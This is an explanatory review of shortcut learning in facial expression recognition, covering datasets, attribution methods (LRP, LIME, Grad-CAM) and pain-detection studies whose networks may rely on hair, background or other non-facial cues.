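# Shortcut learning in facial emotion recognition: reliance on hair, background and other non-facial cues

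## How machines learn to name facial expressions, and what counts as a shortcut

Facial expression recognition (FER) is the task of assigning an image of a face to a category such as happiness, anger or pain. Many papers call it facial emotion recognition, although a photograph shows only the expression, and people smile for reasons other than happiness. Researchers have built FER systems for uses such as social robots, medical care and monitoring tired drivers. Most recent systems are neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets using labelled examples. Researchers train the network on photographs and their labels, without defining a smile, and it can learn to use any visible property that helps predict the label. These properties include the curve of the mouth, but may also include the person's hair, age or make-up, or the wall behind them.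 Researchers call a property a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about.

### From a photograph to a label

*Deep Facial Expression Recognition*, a survey by Li and Deng (2018), describes three stages: preparing the image, extracting features from it, and classifying those features. Preparation starts with a face detector, which draws a box around the face. The software then discards everything outside the box. Most systems also align the face by locating landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, then rotating and scaling the picture so that every face sits in roughly the same position. Li and Deng consider only detection indispensable, but say alignment can raise accuracy substantially. *Improving Facial Emotion Recognition through Dataset Merging and Balanced Training Strategies* (2026) gives the same advice.

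In *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition*, Gaya-Morey, Ramis-Guarinos and colleagues (2024) prepared images for twelve networks. Their software straightened the head using the angle of a line between the eyes, cropped the face, converted the picture to grey and resized it, to 224 by 224 pixels for most of the networks.

The picture then enters the network, usually a convolutional one, in which small filters slide over the image and later layers combine their responses into larger patterns. The last layer produces one score for each category. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. If z_k is the score for category k, its probability is

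p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all the categories. Scores of 2 for happiness, 1 for neutral and 0 for anger give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the system reports happiness.

The training procedure compares that output with the label. The usual penalty is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the labelled category, so the penalty is small for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The procedure then shifts the network's numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over the whole training set many times. The penalty depends only on the label and the probability, so a network that reaches 0.67 for happiness because of the mouth gets the same penalty as one that reaches 0.67 because of a fringe.

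### Action units, and where the labels come from

Researchers need a way to describe expressions without emotion words so that they can specify what a network should respond to. The Facial Action Coding System does this by breaking visible facial movement into numbered action units (AUs), each produced by one muscle or muscle group. For example, AU12, the lip corner puller, raises the corners of the mouth in a smile, and AU4, the brow lowerer, pulls the eyebrows down in a frown.

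Inferring emotions from action units requires further rules. Lucey, Cohn and colleagues (2010), in *The Extended Cohn-Kanade Dataset (CK+)*, accepted a face as happy only if it showed AU12. They counted AU4, a lowered brow, against surprise because they treated it as a sign of negative emotion or attention. Someone with a lowered brow may therefore just be concentrating, so some emotion labels would remain in doubt even if the muscle movements were read perfectly.

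The labels on training images come from three main sources, each prone to its own kind of error. The oldest method is to tell people which face to make. Lucey and colleagues point out that the emotion labels in the original Cohn-Kanade recordings were based on the expression the experimenter requested, whether or not the person managed to make it. They addressed this problem in CK+, a set of 593 short sequences from 123 people, with each sequence running from a neutral face to the peak of a posed expression. Trained coders listed the action units at every peak, and only 327 sequences met the criteria for one of seven emotions.

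Experimenters can also provoke an expression and infer its label from the event. *AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017) reviews several such collections. To produce surprise for one of them, the Belfast database, experimenters set off a loud noise while a participant searched for something in a box. A startled person may laugh, however, and Belfast's creators also used participants' reports of what they had felt. Such collections contain real reactions, but from few people and in a limited range of settings.

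Most large datasets now rest on the third method, in which annotators look at a photograph from the web and decide what the face expresses. Researchers call such images "in-the-wild" data, as against the posed data of the laboratory. Three of these datasets recur throughout the literature:

- **FER2013** contains 35,887 grey face crops of only 48 by 48 pixels. Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues (2013), in *Challenges in Representation Learning*, describe how its makers took the labels from image-search keywords and had people reject the wrong ones.
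- **RAF-DB** contains 29,672 photographs from the image site Flickr. Li, Deng and Du (2017), in *Reliable Crowdsourcing and Deep Locality-Preserving Learning for Expression Recognition in the Wild*, collected about 40 judgements of each picture from a pool of 315 annotators.
- **AffectNet** contains more than a million web images, about 450,000 of them labelled by hand, with a single annotator for most pictures.

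These labels are opinions, and people's opinions of faces differ. When Mollahosseini and colleagues had two annotators label each of 36,000 AffectNet images, the annotators agreed on 60.7% of them. On FER2013, Goodfellow and colleagues measured human accuracy at about 65% (±5 points) in a small test, while the winning entry in their 2013 contest scored 71%. The program may have scored higher because it could learn the dataset's labeling patterns from 28,709 training images, which the human volunteers had not studied, rather than because it recognized expressions better.

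The images in FER2013 and AffectNet came from web searches that combined emotion words with words for gender, age or ethnicity. AffectNet's queries included "joyful girl", "furious young lady" and "astonished senior". The results of such searches depend on which pictures people post and how they caption them. If the web has more pictures of joyful girls than of furious ones, the dataset will too, unless someone corrects for it. In AffectNet's test set, when two annotators disagreed and one had picked the emotion in the search phrase, that emotion became the label.

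The "Smiling" label in CelebA, a fifth dataset, makes it convenient for studying shortcuts, although the dataset was not built for emotion research. *Heterogeneous Face Attribute Estimation* (2017) describes it as more than 200,000 pictures of over 10,000 celebrities, each marked yes or no for 40 attributes. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), which introduced the dataset, puts the total at about eight million labels. *Registration-free Face-SSD* (2019) reproduces the full list of attributes, which includes blond hair, bangs, heavy make-up, earrings, lipstick and hats as well as "Smiling". A researcher can therefore count how often smiles and lipstick appear together without labelling any new images.

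### Clever Hans and the cow on the beach

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans tapped out correct answers to arithmetic questions with his hoof by reacting to small movements of the people asking them. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) borrowed his name for image classifiers that also reach correct answers by relying on unintended cues.

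Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an older type of classifier, based on hand-designed image statistics called Fisher vectors. It had been trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs of everyday objects, and recognised horses with excellent test accuracy. The researchers computed attribution maps, which score each pixel by its contribution to a model's output. For some horse photographs, the highest scores were on a line of text in the lower left corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse images carried such a tag, and the tags had been in this widely used benchmark for almost a decade. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's evidence for "horse" fell sharply, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse".

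For a neural network trained on the same pictures, the maps highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag made almost no difference. However, the network had learned to use padding as a cue for aeroplanes. The software padded every photograph to make it square, and aeroplane photographs tended to have plain blue borders.

A year later, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) set out a general theory in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, arguing that many separately reported failures had the same structure. In their simplest example, a network must tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scores very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes can appear anywhere, it does no better than chance, because it had learned the positions instead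 of the shapes. They also describe a model that recognised cows on grass but missed them on a beach. Another model detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by identifying the hospital, for instance from a metal token that its staff placed in the picture, and relying on how common pneumonia was there.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by two conditions: the rule must do well on data drawn in the same way as the training data, and it must fail on data drawn differently. The usual practice in machine learning cannot check the second condition, because it splits one collection at random into a training part and a test part, and both contain the same accidental patterns. A rule based on shape and a rule based on position score equally well on such a test, so even very high accuracy does not show which one a network has learned. Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets do not reliably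 help either, since a correlation that runs through the source of the pictures will also run through a bigger sample of them. The cross-entropy loss adds to the problem, because it tends to stop a network from learning other predictors once a simple one is enough.

Statisticians and computer scientists had already studied parts of this problem as dataset bias, covariate shift and anti-causal learning. The 2020 paper added a common definition and a warning against attributing a good score to a high-level ability when a simple correlation would explain it equally well.

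A drop in accuracy on new data is a reason to look for a shortcut, but establishing one requires identifying the feature the classifier relies on. Li and colleagues tested a simple classifier that chose among six emotions. It was right 39% of the time when trained on CK+ and tested on RAF-DB, and 62% of the time when trained on RAF-DB and tested on CK+. Classifiers trained and tested on the same collection commonly exceed 90% on CK+. Li and colleagues also had coders list the action units in a sample of RAF-DB, and found them far more varied than those in posed expressions like CK+'s. A model that had learned only the muscle movements of posed anger would therefore make mistakes on real-life anger, even without using a shortcut.

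Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution depends on who is judging. For FER, the natural choice is to rely on the movement of the face, and the rest of this discussion adopts it. The problem is harder if annotators judge the same expression differently on different faces, which is known as annotation bias. A model that learns this bias will keep scoring well as long as similar annotators label the test data, and the second of Geirhos and colleagues' two tests will not detect it.

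### Hair, skin and muscle

An FER model can use three kinds of cues. Non-facial cues lie outside the face and include hair, neck, clothing and background. Appearance cues are visible features of the face other than expression, such as age, skin tone, make-up, a beard, or how symmetrical the face is at rest. The third kind is the expression itself, the facial movement that action units describe.

Appearance is harder to separate from expression than the background is. A wall behind the face has nothing to do with a smile, so a model can do without it, but wrinkles around the eyes come with both age and smiling. Lipstick changes the contrast in the region where AU12 appears, so a model that responds to pixels around the mouth may be responding to the lipstick or to the facial movement. Make-up is common in the data. Commercial face-analysis software that Mollahosseini and colleagues ran on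 50,000 AffectNet images detected eye make-up on 51% of the faces and lip make-up on 41%.

Some older systems avoided part of this difficulty by design. In the baseline that Lucey and colleagues published with CK+, one set of measurements consisted only of the positions of 68 points on the face minus their positions in the same person's neutral frame. These measurements exclude hair and cancel out much of what is permanent about a face. But a photograph from the web has no neutral frame to subtract, and a convolutional network processes every pixel in its input.

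Cropping reduces non-facial cues but does not eliminate them, although Li and Deng speak of removing "background and non-face areas" and *A Survey on Facial Expression Recognition of Static and Dynamic Emotions* (2024) presents alignment as a way to eliminate background. Faces are roughly oval, and an oval that touches all four sides of a rectangular crop fills about 79% of it. Even the tightest crop therefore leaves about a fifth of the picture for hair, neck and background, and real crops are usually looser. A fringe or a hand can also cover part of the face, where cropping cannot remove it. Rotating and scaling the picture moves this material without deleting it. Some datasets let users choose whether to work with cropped images. CelebA, according to *A Jointly Learned Deep Architecture for Facial Attribute Analysis and Face Detection* (2017), comes both as aligned crops and as raw photographs.

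Khaireddin and Chen (2021), in *Facial Emotion Recognition*, trained a network that reached 73.28% accuracy on the FER2013 dataset and published attribution maps for seven pictures, one per emotion category. Even at 48 by 48 pixels, the cropped pictures still contained hair, background and, in one case, a hand. The maps placed most of the weight on facial features and little on the hand or on the hair in three of the pictures. They also highlighted some background pixels in three of the seven, but seven pictures are too few to show how often this happens.

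A model can also learn to rely on hair when training begins without emotion labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar internal descriptions to two altered copies of one photograph and different descriptions to different photographs. Both copies show the same person with the same haircut, so the network can easily match them by hair. Shu, Gu and colleagues (2022) named identity and hair style as such shortcuts in *Revisiting Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Facial Expression Recognition* and designed their training method to address them.

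### An invented example

To see the arithmetic of a shortcut, suppose a training set has 1,000 happy and 1,000 angry faces, with hair as follows.

| | Long hair | Short hair |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 800 | 200 |
| Angry | 300 | 700 |

The rule "long hair means happy, short hair means angry" correctly labels 800 happy people and 700 angry ones in a collection of 2,000, an accuracy of 75%. A random test split from the same collection would give about the same accuracy. In a new collection where hair length is unrelated to mood, accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance. If the new collection reversed the pattern, with long hair on 300 of the happy faces and 800 of the angry ones, accuracy would be 25%. In all these collections, the rule labels every angry person with long hair as happy.

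A real network would probably combine hair with the expression rather than rely on hair alone. Long hair is 800/300, or about 2.7, times as common among the happy faces as among the angry ones. A faint scowl might, by itself, make anger twice as likely as happiness. If hair and expression are independent within each category, that scowl with long hair gives odds of 4 to 3 for happiness, and with short hair it gives odds of 7 to 1 for anger. If a furious expression by itself favours anger by 20 to 1, the network still gives anger a probability of about 88% when the hair is long.

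Relying on hair mainly harms recognition of subtle expressions, so a test that uses only exaggerated, posed faces may miss the shortcut altogether. Within the original collection, using hair improves the network's score, so training will favour the shortcut until the data or the method changes.

### What a case has to prove

Reports of shortcuts in FER make three different claims, and evidence for one often passes for evidence of another.

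The weakest claim is that the model "looks at" a cue, meaning that an attribution map puts weight on it. Khaireddin and Chen's highlighted background pixels support a claim of this kind. Such a map shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of. Weight along the hairline could reflect the hair's length, its colour, or just the edge where the forehead ends.

The claim that a cue changes a model's output is stronger than the claim that the two are associated. Comparing photographs of different people cannot establish it, because long-haired people in a sample may also smile more broadly. To test it directly, researchers can make a counterfactual edit, changing only the hair in one photograph, and run the model again. *Facing Asymmetry* (Büchner, Penzel and colleagues, 2024) explicitly distinguishes association from intervention in the case of facial symmetry. Lapuschkin and colleagues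 had both kinds of evidence that their horse classifier relied on a source tag, first from the map and then from cutting and pasting the tag, which is why it has become the standard example. The size of the change also matters, since an edit that lowers the score for happiness from 0.95 to 0.90 still leaves happiness as the model's answer.

The most serious claim is that the cue harms a group, meaning that people who share some feature get worse results because of it. A cue can affect the output without doing this, since the changes may be tiny or may affect everyone equally. A gap between groups does not prove a shortcut either, because a model can do badly on older faces if it saw few of them in training or if annotators labelled them less consistently. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about unfair algorithms in general, attributing some of the problems to shortcuts but not all.

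Overall accuracy can also hide the harm. In the invented data, the hair rule is right for 73% of the long-haired people and 78% of the short-haired ones, a gap that many auditors would find unremarkable. Yet it misclassifies every angry long-haired person and every happy short-haired person. Auditors would see this pattern only if they counted errors separately for each combination of hair length and expression.

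## A network trained to tell pain from happiness and disgust

Weitz, Hassan and colleagues (2019), in *Deep-learned faces of pain and emotions*, trained a network to tell faces in pain from happy and disgusted ones, then used two kinds of attribution map to find which parts of the image it relied on. Some of the maps highlighted hair, and one highlighted part of the neck. The researchers envisaged cameras in hospitals and nursing homes that might alert staff when a patient who cannot speak is in pain. Disgust makes the task harder because it involves almost the same action units as pain. Weitz's master's thesis, *Applying explainable artificial intelligence for deep learning networks to decode facial expressions* (2018), on which the paper is based, includes many details that the paper omits.

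### The recordings and the training

The videos came from the BioVid Heat Pain Database, which covers 90 volunteers aged 18 to 65, half of them women. According to the University of Magdeburg's page *The BioVid Heat Pain Database*, experimenters applied heat at four intensities adjusted to each person's pain threshold and tolerance. Each person received every intensity 20 times in random order, and the database provides a 5.5-second clip for each stimulus. The volunteers also posed pain and several emotions in one-minute videos.

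Weitz and colleagues took 24,012 pain frames of 87 people from the heat clips, using the two highest intensities. For happiness and disgust, they used the one-minute videos and hand-picked frames in which the emotion was visible, 24,075 per emotion, from 75 people. They cropped all the images around the face, but some hair, neck and background remained.

They started with VGG-Face, a convolutional network trained to recognise people by their faces, and fine-tuned it by continuing its training on the new task. According to Weitz's thesis, only the last three layers changed. The earlier layers kept the filters they had learned for telling people apart, a task in which the permanent features of a face matter more than its expression.

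Weitz and colleagues tested the network with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into five parts, or folds, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every fold. Accuracy averaged 59.3% and ranged from 54% to 67%, where guessing would give about 33%. They made their maps with the network from the best fold. That network recognised 73% of the disgusted images, 69% of the pain images and 57% of the happy images. It classified 28% of the happy images as pain.

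The network scored at least 99.7% on its training frames in every fold, so it had come close to memorising them. Memorising is easy with data like these because neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, and the 72,000 frames show at most 90 people.

### Passing the score back through the network

The first of the two attribution methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the score the network gave to its chosen category and divides it among the pixels. It works backwards one layer at a time. Each unit in the network, or neuron, passes its share of the score to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

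R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, z_ij is neuron i's contribution to neuron j, and z_j is the sum of all contributions to neuron j. If a neuron feeds several others, its relevance is the sum of the relevance passed back from each.

Suppose a tiny network has three input pixels, one each on the brow, mouth and hair, which feed two neurons, A and B. A receives 3 from the brow and 1 from the mouth, for a total of 4. B receives 1 from the mouth and 1 from the hair, for a total of 2. The output neuron for pain adds A's total to twice B's, so its score is 4 + 4 = 8.

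In the backward pass, A and B each get a relevance of 4. A's share splits three to one, giving 3 to the brow and 1 to the mouth. B's share splits evenly, giving 2 to the mouth and 2 to the hair. The final scores are 3 for the brow, 3 for the mouth and 2 for the hair, which add up to the network's output of 8.

The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives +5 and −4.9, the total is 0.1, and the rule splits a relevance of 1 into +50 for one input and −49 for the other. To prevent this, users of LRP can add a small number to the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions separately. Each choice produces a different explanation of the same decision. Weitz and colleagues tried four variants and relied most on one that emphasises the positive contributions.

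### Greying out patches

The second method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It divides the image into patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, greys out random combinations of them, and records how the network's output changes. It then fits the results with a simple formula in which each patch adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

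Take a picture with three patches, for which a network gives these probabilities of pain:

| Greyed-out patch | Probability of pain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| Mouth | 0.50 |
| Hair | 0.60 |
| Background | 0.85 |

The formula that fits is

probability = 0.35 + 0.30 × mouth + 0.20 × hair − 0.05 × background

where each patch counts as 1 when it is visible and 0 when it is grey. LIME would colour the mouth and the hair green, as support for pain, and the background red.

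The formula also predicts a probability of 0.30 when mouth and hair are both grey. If the network gives 0.40 instead, no formula of this kind can match all five results, and LIME uses the closest fit. In practice, LIME tests many combinations of grey patches and gives more weight to those that resemble the original picture. It then keeps only a fixed number of patches to make the result readable.

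### What the maps marked

Weitz and colleagues first applied LRP and LIME to two BioVid images of one person, taken at the second-highest and highest heat levels. The network classified the first as happiness and the second as pain. LRP highlighted the eyes, nose and mouth in both images, and the results were so similar that the researchers suspected this was why the network performed poorly. LIME highlighted the area between the eyes in one image, parts of the nose and an eye in the other, and patches outside the face in both. In the second image, it marked part of the neck as supporting the pain classification.

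They then tested the network on six images from other collections. Four came from the Actor Study, an unpublished set of posed expressions, and showed happiness or disgust. The network classified all four correctly. LRP highlighted the eyes and mouth for happiness and the nose and eyes for disgust, and LIME highlighted largely the same regions. Where LIME marked the background in these pictures, it marked it as evidence against the correct emotion.

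The other two images showed people in pain and came from the UNBC-McMaster archive, which contains videos of patients with shoulder pain as they move their arms. The network recognised the pain in one of them. For that image, LIME found that parts of the face lowered the score for pain and a patch of hair raised it. The network mistook the other patient's pain for disgust, and LIME marked the wrinkled nose and, again, areas of hair. LRP assigned the weight for pain to the nostrils.

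Weitz and colleagues concluded that the network uses areas outside the face, and that its use of hair partly explains its poor accuracy. Manresa-Yee, Ramis and Buades (2023), in *Analysis of Gender Differences in Facial Expression Recognition Based on Deep Learning*, later summarised the result as showing that the network used the background as well as the face.

### How much the hair patches prove

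The evidence that the network relied on hair comes from two images, and the network misclassified one of them. Neither image came from the BioVid test that produced the 67%, so they cannot show why the network failed there. The comparison with the Actor Study is also confounded, because all the pain images came from one archive and all the emotion images from another. If hair takes up more of the picture in the UNBC-McMaster crops, LIME could mark it more often there for that reason alone.

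Weitz's thesis interprets similar maps differently. From 16 BioVid images of four people, Weitz concludes that areas not directly related to the face were generally "not helpful" for recognising pain and happiness. The network had misclassified 10 of those images, so most of the maps explain mistakes. Weitz also concludes that the network had learned features that do not depend on the dataset, because the maps for the six outside images highlighted much the same features as those for the BioVid images, but six images are again too few to support the claim.

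LRP and LIME measure different things, so their disagreement does not show which one is right. LRP divides up a score that the network has already produced. LIME changes the picture and runs the network again, which brings it closer to the counterfactual edit that would resolve the disagreement. But a grey patch in place of hair is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may be reacting to the patch itself rather than to the missing hair.

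LIME's patches also make its explanations harder to interpret. Their borders depend on colour, so dark hair against pale skin will tend to form its own patch, while blond hair may merge with the forehead. Weitz and colleagues had LIME display the five most important patches, which may well include some outside the face even if their effect is tiny. They published the coloured patches without the weights, so readers can't tell whether a hair patch raises the probability of pain by 0.20, which would be a serious finding, or by 0.01, which would hardly matter.

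Other researchers have worked around some of these problems. Manresa-Yee and colleagues stretched each LIME map onto a standard face shape and averaged the maps for all the test images of an expression, which shows whether a region matters consistently or only in one photograph. In research on newborns' pain, Pirie, Ferreira and colleagues developed explanations based on regions of the face, partly because people and models differ in the features they use to identify pain.

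### Felt pain and posed happiness

The network could also have learned cues other than hair, because every pain frame came from one part of BioVid and every happy or disgusted frame from another. Any consistent difference between the two parts, such as in lighting or how people held their heads, would predict the label. *Using Explainable AI to Identify Differences Between Clinical and Experimental Pain Detection* (Prajod, Huber and André, 2022) describes a 2019 experiment by Dai, Broekens and Truong, who trained convolutional networks on combinations of emotion datasets and the UNBC-McMaster archive. The networks did extremely well on images from the same datasets but classified every image of posed pain from elsewhere as no pain. Dai and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned to recognise features of the archive.

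The errors of Weitz's network suggest that it had no such easy cue. If it could tell the two parts of BioVid apart, it should have confused happiness mostly with disgust, which came from the same part, but it called 28% of the happy images pain and only about 15% disgust. A weaker cue could still have played some role. This could be checked with BioVid's one-minute videos, in which the volunteers also posed pain, because a network that had learned the expression should recognise it there. Weitz and colleagues did not use those recordings.

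The labels also differ in kind, because the pain labels record how hot the device was rather than the person's expression. The University of Magdeburg lists 20 of the 87 people as showing no visible reaction to the heat. Weitz and colleagues kept all 87, so about 23% of their pain frames show people from that group. Reactions also take time. At the highest heat, Prajod and colleagues put the start of visible activity about two seconds into the clip and the peak around four seconds. Each person contributed 138 pain frames at each intensity, about the length of one full clip at 25 frames per second. If Weitz and colleagues used full clips, roughly a third of the frames would come from before any reaction.

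A person had chosen the happy and disgusted frames, by contrast, because the emotion was visible. (Weitz writes that emotional pictures induced these expressions, while the University of Magdeburg describes them as posed.) A network could therefore do fairly well with the rule that a blank face means pain. This shortcut would rely on the face itself, and it would explain why the network might classify a faint smile as pain. Weitz suggests a related explanation, which is that many of the images labelled as pain looked more like a smile. Either could account for many of the errors on happy faces, even if the network ignored hair. Running the network on BioVid's clips without painful heat would show whether it classifies a resting face as pain.

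If the same people appeared in both the training and test folds, the network could have matched a test frame to a nearly identical one that it had memorised. Neither the paper nor the thesis specifies how the folds were made, but Weitz appears to have kept each person's frames together. Each person contributed 276 pain frames, and the best fold's test set had 4,692 of them, which is exactly 17 people. Dividing the frames at random into fifths would have given about 4,802. The test set's 4,815 frames for each emotion fit either method, since they equal both 15 people at 321 frames each and exactly a fifth of the total. The network's 59% accuracy also suggests that people were kept together, since it would have scored far higher if it had seen nearly identical frames in training.

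This makes the test fairer, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts. A network can memorise the hair and skin of the people in its training set. This may not improve its accuracy on new people, but it can still skew its predictions when a new person resembles someone in the training set.

### Later work on pain

Weitz's decision to retrain only the last layers may have contributed to the low accuracy. Prajod, Schiller and colleagues (2021) tested a similar choice in *Do Deep Neural Networks Forget Facial Action Units?* They trained a network to recognise eight categories of expression in AffectNet, then retrained it to detect pain using 1,000 images from the UNBC-McMaster archive. They made six versions, keeping between zero and five of the network's five blocks of convolutional layers frozen. With all five frozen, the network found 54% of the pain images of four new people. With none frozen, it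 found 71% but also raised more false alarms, and overall accuracy barely changed.

Learning to recognize pain made the network worse at recognizing some emotions, chiefly surprise and contempt. Prajod and colleagues subtracted one version's LRP maps from another's and guessed that the network had lost attention to AU5, which raises the upper eyelid, and AU14, which makes a dimple, neither of which is typical of pain. To test this, they trained simple classifiers to detect each action unit from the network's internal features. Raised eyelids usually came with an open mouth in the test images, so they cropped out the mouth to keep the classifier from relying on it.

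The classifiers did slightly worse with features from the fully retrained network. Their F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 74.1% to 72.4% for AU14 and from 84.4% to 83.9% for AU5. Both differences were statistically significant over 500 repeated runs, but the runs reused the same images, and the AU5 difference was only half a percentage point. Still, the study tested an impression drawn from a map, which Weitz and colleagues did not do for hair.

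Features learned from one kind of pain can help a network classify another. *Faces of Experimental Pain* (Prajod, Schiller and colleagues, 2024) used features from a network trained on BioVid's heat pain to classify videos of people receiving electrical stimulation. The simpler of its two classifiers reached 59% on the validation videos, against 40% for the organisers' video baseline, but recognised only 17% of the videos without pain. BioVid also remains a reference point for newer research, including *PainFormer* (2025), which presents a general-purpose vision model for pain assessment, and *ReMiX-MAE* (2026), on facial videos from clinics.

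Some later maps look more reassuring than Weitz's. *Evaluating the Effectiveness Generalizability and Explainability of Video Swin Transformers* (2024) tested a newer type of network that processes video, and the maps highlighted regions of the face associated with pain. The best F1 score was 0.59, which the study reported as a record. However, a network whose maps highlight only the face can still have learned a rule that works in only one dataset.

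In the clearest example, Prajod and colleagues (2022) trained one network on shoulder pain from UNBC-McMaster and another on heat pain from BioVid, this time leaving out the 20 people who had not reacted. They tested each network on both datasets. The BioVid network was 70% accurate on BioVid and 67% accurate on UNBC-McMaster. The shoulder-pain network's accuracy fell from 83% on UNBC-McMaster to 59% on BioVid, mostly because it labeled 72% of the pain-free BioVid images as showing pain.

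The maps suggested that the shoulder-pain network relied more on closed eyes and the BioVid network more on visible teeth. Tests on the networks' internal features supported both ideas, and the result held when the researchers retrained the networks four more times. The patients in the shoulder-pain videos usually closed their eyes only when in pain. Many of the BioVid volunteers closed theirs whether or not they were in pain, including in about 20% of the pain-free test images. Closing the eyes is a real part of many pain expressions, so a map centred on the eyes would look correct, but the shoulder-pain network might raise an alarm for a sleeping patient on a hospital ward.

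## Measuring how much of the evidence lies in the right part of the face

Weitz and colleagues inspected their maps by eye, one photograph at a time, which is slow and depends heavily on the viewer's judgment. Rieger, Kollmann and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Deep Learning-based Decisions for Facial Expression Recognition*, measured the maps instead. They trained a network to detect single action units, drew a box on each face around the place where the muscle moves, and computed how much of the map's weight fell inside the box. Action units suit this method better than emotions do, since evidence for a lowered brow should come from around the brows.

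### A box for each action unit

The network was a reduced version of ResNet, a widely used convolutional network. It took face crops of 112 by 112 pixels and gave a separate probability for each of eight action units that can indicate pain. The training images came from CK+ and the Actor Study, a set of posed expressions that also supplied four of Weitz's test pictures. In each round, Rieger and colleagues held back part of the Actor Study for testing, evidently one actor at a time. They then tested the best network on the UNBC-McMaster archive of shoulder-pain patients, which had not been used in training.

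On the Actor Study, the network reached an F1 score of 0.68 for AU4, the lowered brow. OpenFace, a toolkit for analysing faces, reached 0.42, and it also did worse on the other six action units that both could detect. The network had an advantage because it had trained on other actors from the same recordings, and OpenFace had not. On the shoulder-pain archive, the network scored only 0.19 for AU4.

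Rieger and colleagues made their maps with LRP, which passes the network's score back to the pixels, and placed the boxes automatically using facial landmarks. For each image they computed

μ = positive relevance inside the box / positive relevance in the whole image

and averaged it over the images in which the network had correctly found the action unit.

| Action unit | F1, Actor Study | F1, UNBC-McMaster | μ, Actor Study | μ, CK+ | μ, UNBC-McMaster |
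|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU4, lowered brow | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| AU6, raised cheeks | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| AU7, tightened eyelids | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| AU9, wrinkled nose | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| AU10, raised upper lip | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| AU25, parted lips | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| AU26, dropped jaw | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
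| AU27, mouth stretched open | 0.57 | – | 0.49 | 0.34 | – |

The 23 averages range from 0.20, for AU10 on the Actor Study, to 0.736, for AU9 on CK+, and only six exceed 0.5. Some of the shoulder-pain figures are based on very few images, with only seven for AU10. Rieger and colleagues also published four example maps for AU4. In those with low μ, much of the weight lay on the white background in the lower part of the crop. The researchers concluded that the network's decisions were not reasonable given what is known about faces, and suspected either a bias in the data or overfitting.

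A network can have a high μ and still perform poorly. For the wrinkled nose, μ on the shoulder-pain archive was 0.69, but the F1 score was 0.09. The average covers only correct detections, so it leaves out missed cases and false alarms.

### The size of the box

If the box around the brows covers 15% of the image, a map that spreads its weight evenly has a μ of 0.15. A μ of 0.5 would be more than three times that, and pixels inside the box would carry, on average, nearly six times as much weight as pixels outside. But if the box covered half the image, a μ of 0.5 would mean that the map gave the brows no extra weight. Rieger and colleagues did not report the size of their boxes, so we can't tell which of their averages are low.

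Comparing one action unit with another is unreliable for the same reason. Comparing the same action unit across datasets is fairer, because the landmarks scale the box to the face. For the wrinkled nose, μ was 0.74 on CK+ and 0.36 on the Actor Study, and box size is unlikely to explain the difference. Something in the actors' pictures seems to draw weight away from the nose. But the Actor Study has the higher values for the three action units that open the mouth, so its pictures can't simply be more distracting overall.

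Relevance outside the box may also fall on the face. People in pain often lower their brows and tighten their eyelids at the same time, so a network could use the eyelids as evidence of lowered brows. That would be a kind of shortcut, and it would fail on someone who frowns without squinting, but it wouldn't involve hair or background. Because μ treats everything outside the box the same, it can't establish how much the network relied on non-facial cues. Dividing the relevance into the box, the rest of the face and everything else would have separated facial from non-facial cues.

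The relevance assigned to the white background may partly result from how LRP calculates it. In LRP's basic rule, a pixel's contribution to the first layer is its brightness multiplied by a weight. Rieger and colleagues scaled brightness from 0 to 1, so under that rule a black pixel gets no relevance regardless of what the network has learned, while a white one can get a lot. They used an adapted version of the rule, which may behave differently. Changing the background colour and running the network again would have been a better test.

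### Grad-CAM

Most later studies use a different kind of map, called Grad-CAM. It uses the last convolutional layer, where each filter produces a small grid of numbers showing how strongly it responded in each part of the picture. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the method, describes the result as a coarse map of the regions that matter for a chosen category.

The software first computes how much the category's score would change if a filter responded slightly more strongly at each position, and averages this over all positions. The average is the filter's weight, α_k. It then adds up the filters' grids A^k using these weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

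map = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k)

Suppose a network's last layer has three filters and a grid of only two by two, and that the category is happiness.

| Part of the image | Lip filter (weight 0.5) | Hair filter (weight 0.2) | Brow filter (weight −0.4) | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Upper right | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Lower left | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Lower right | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

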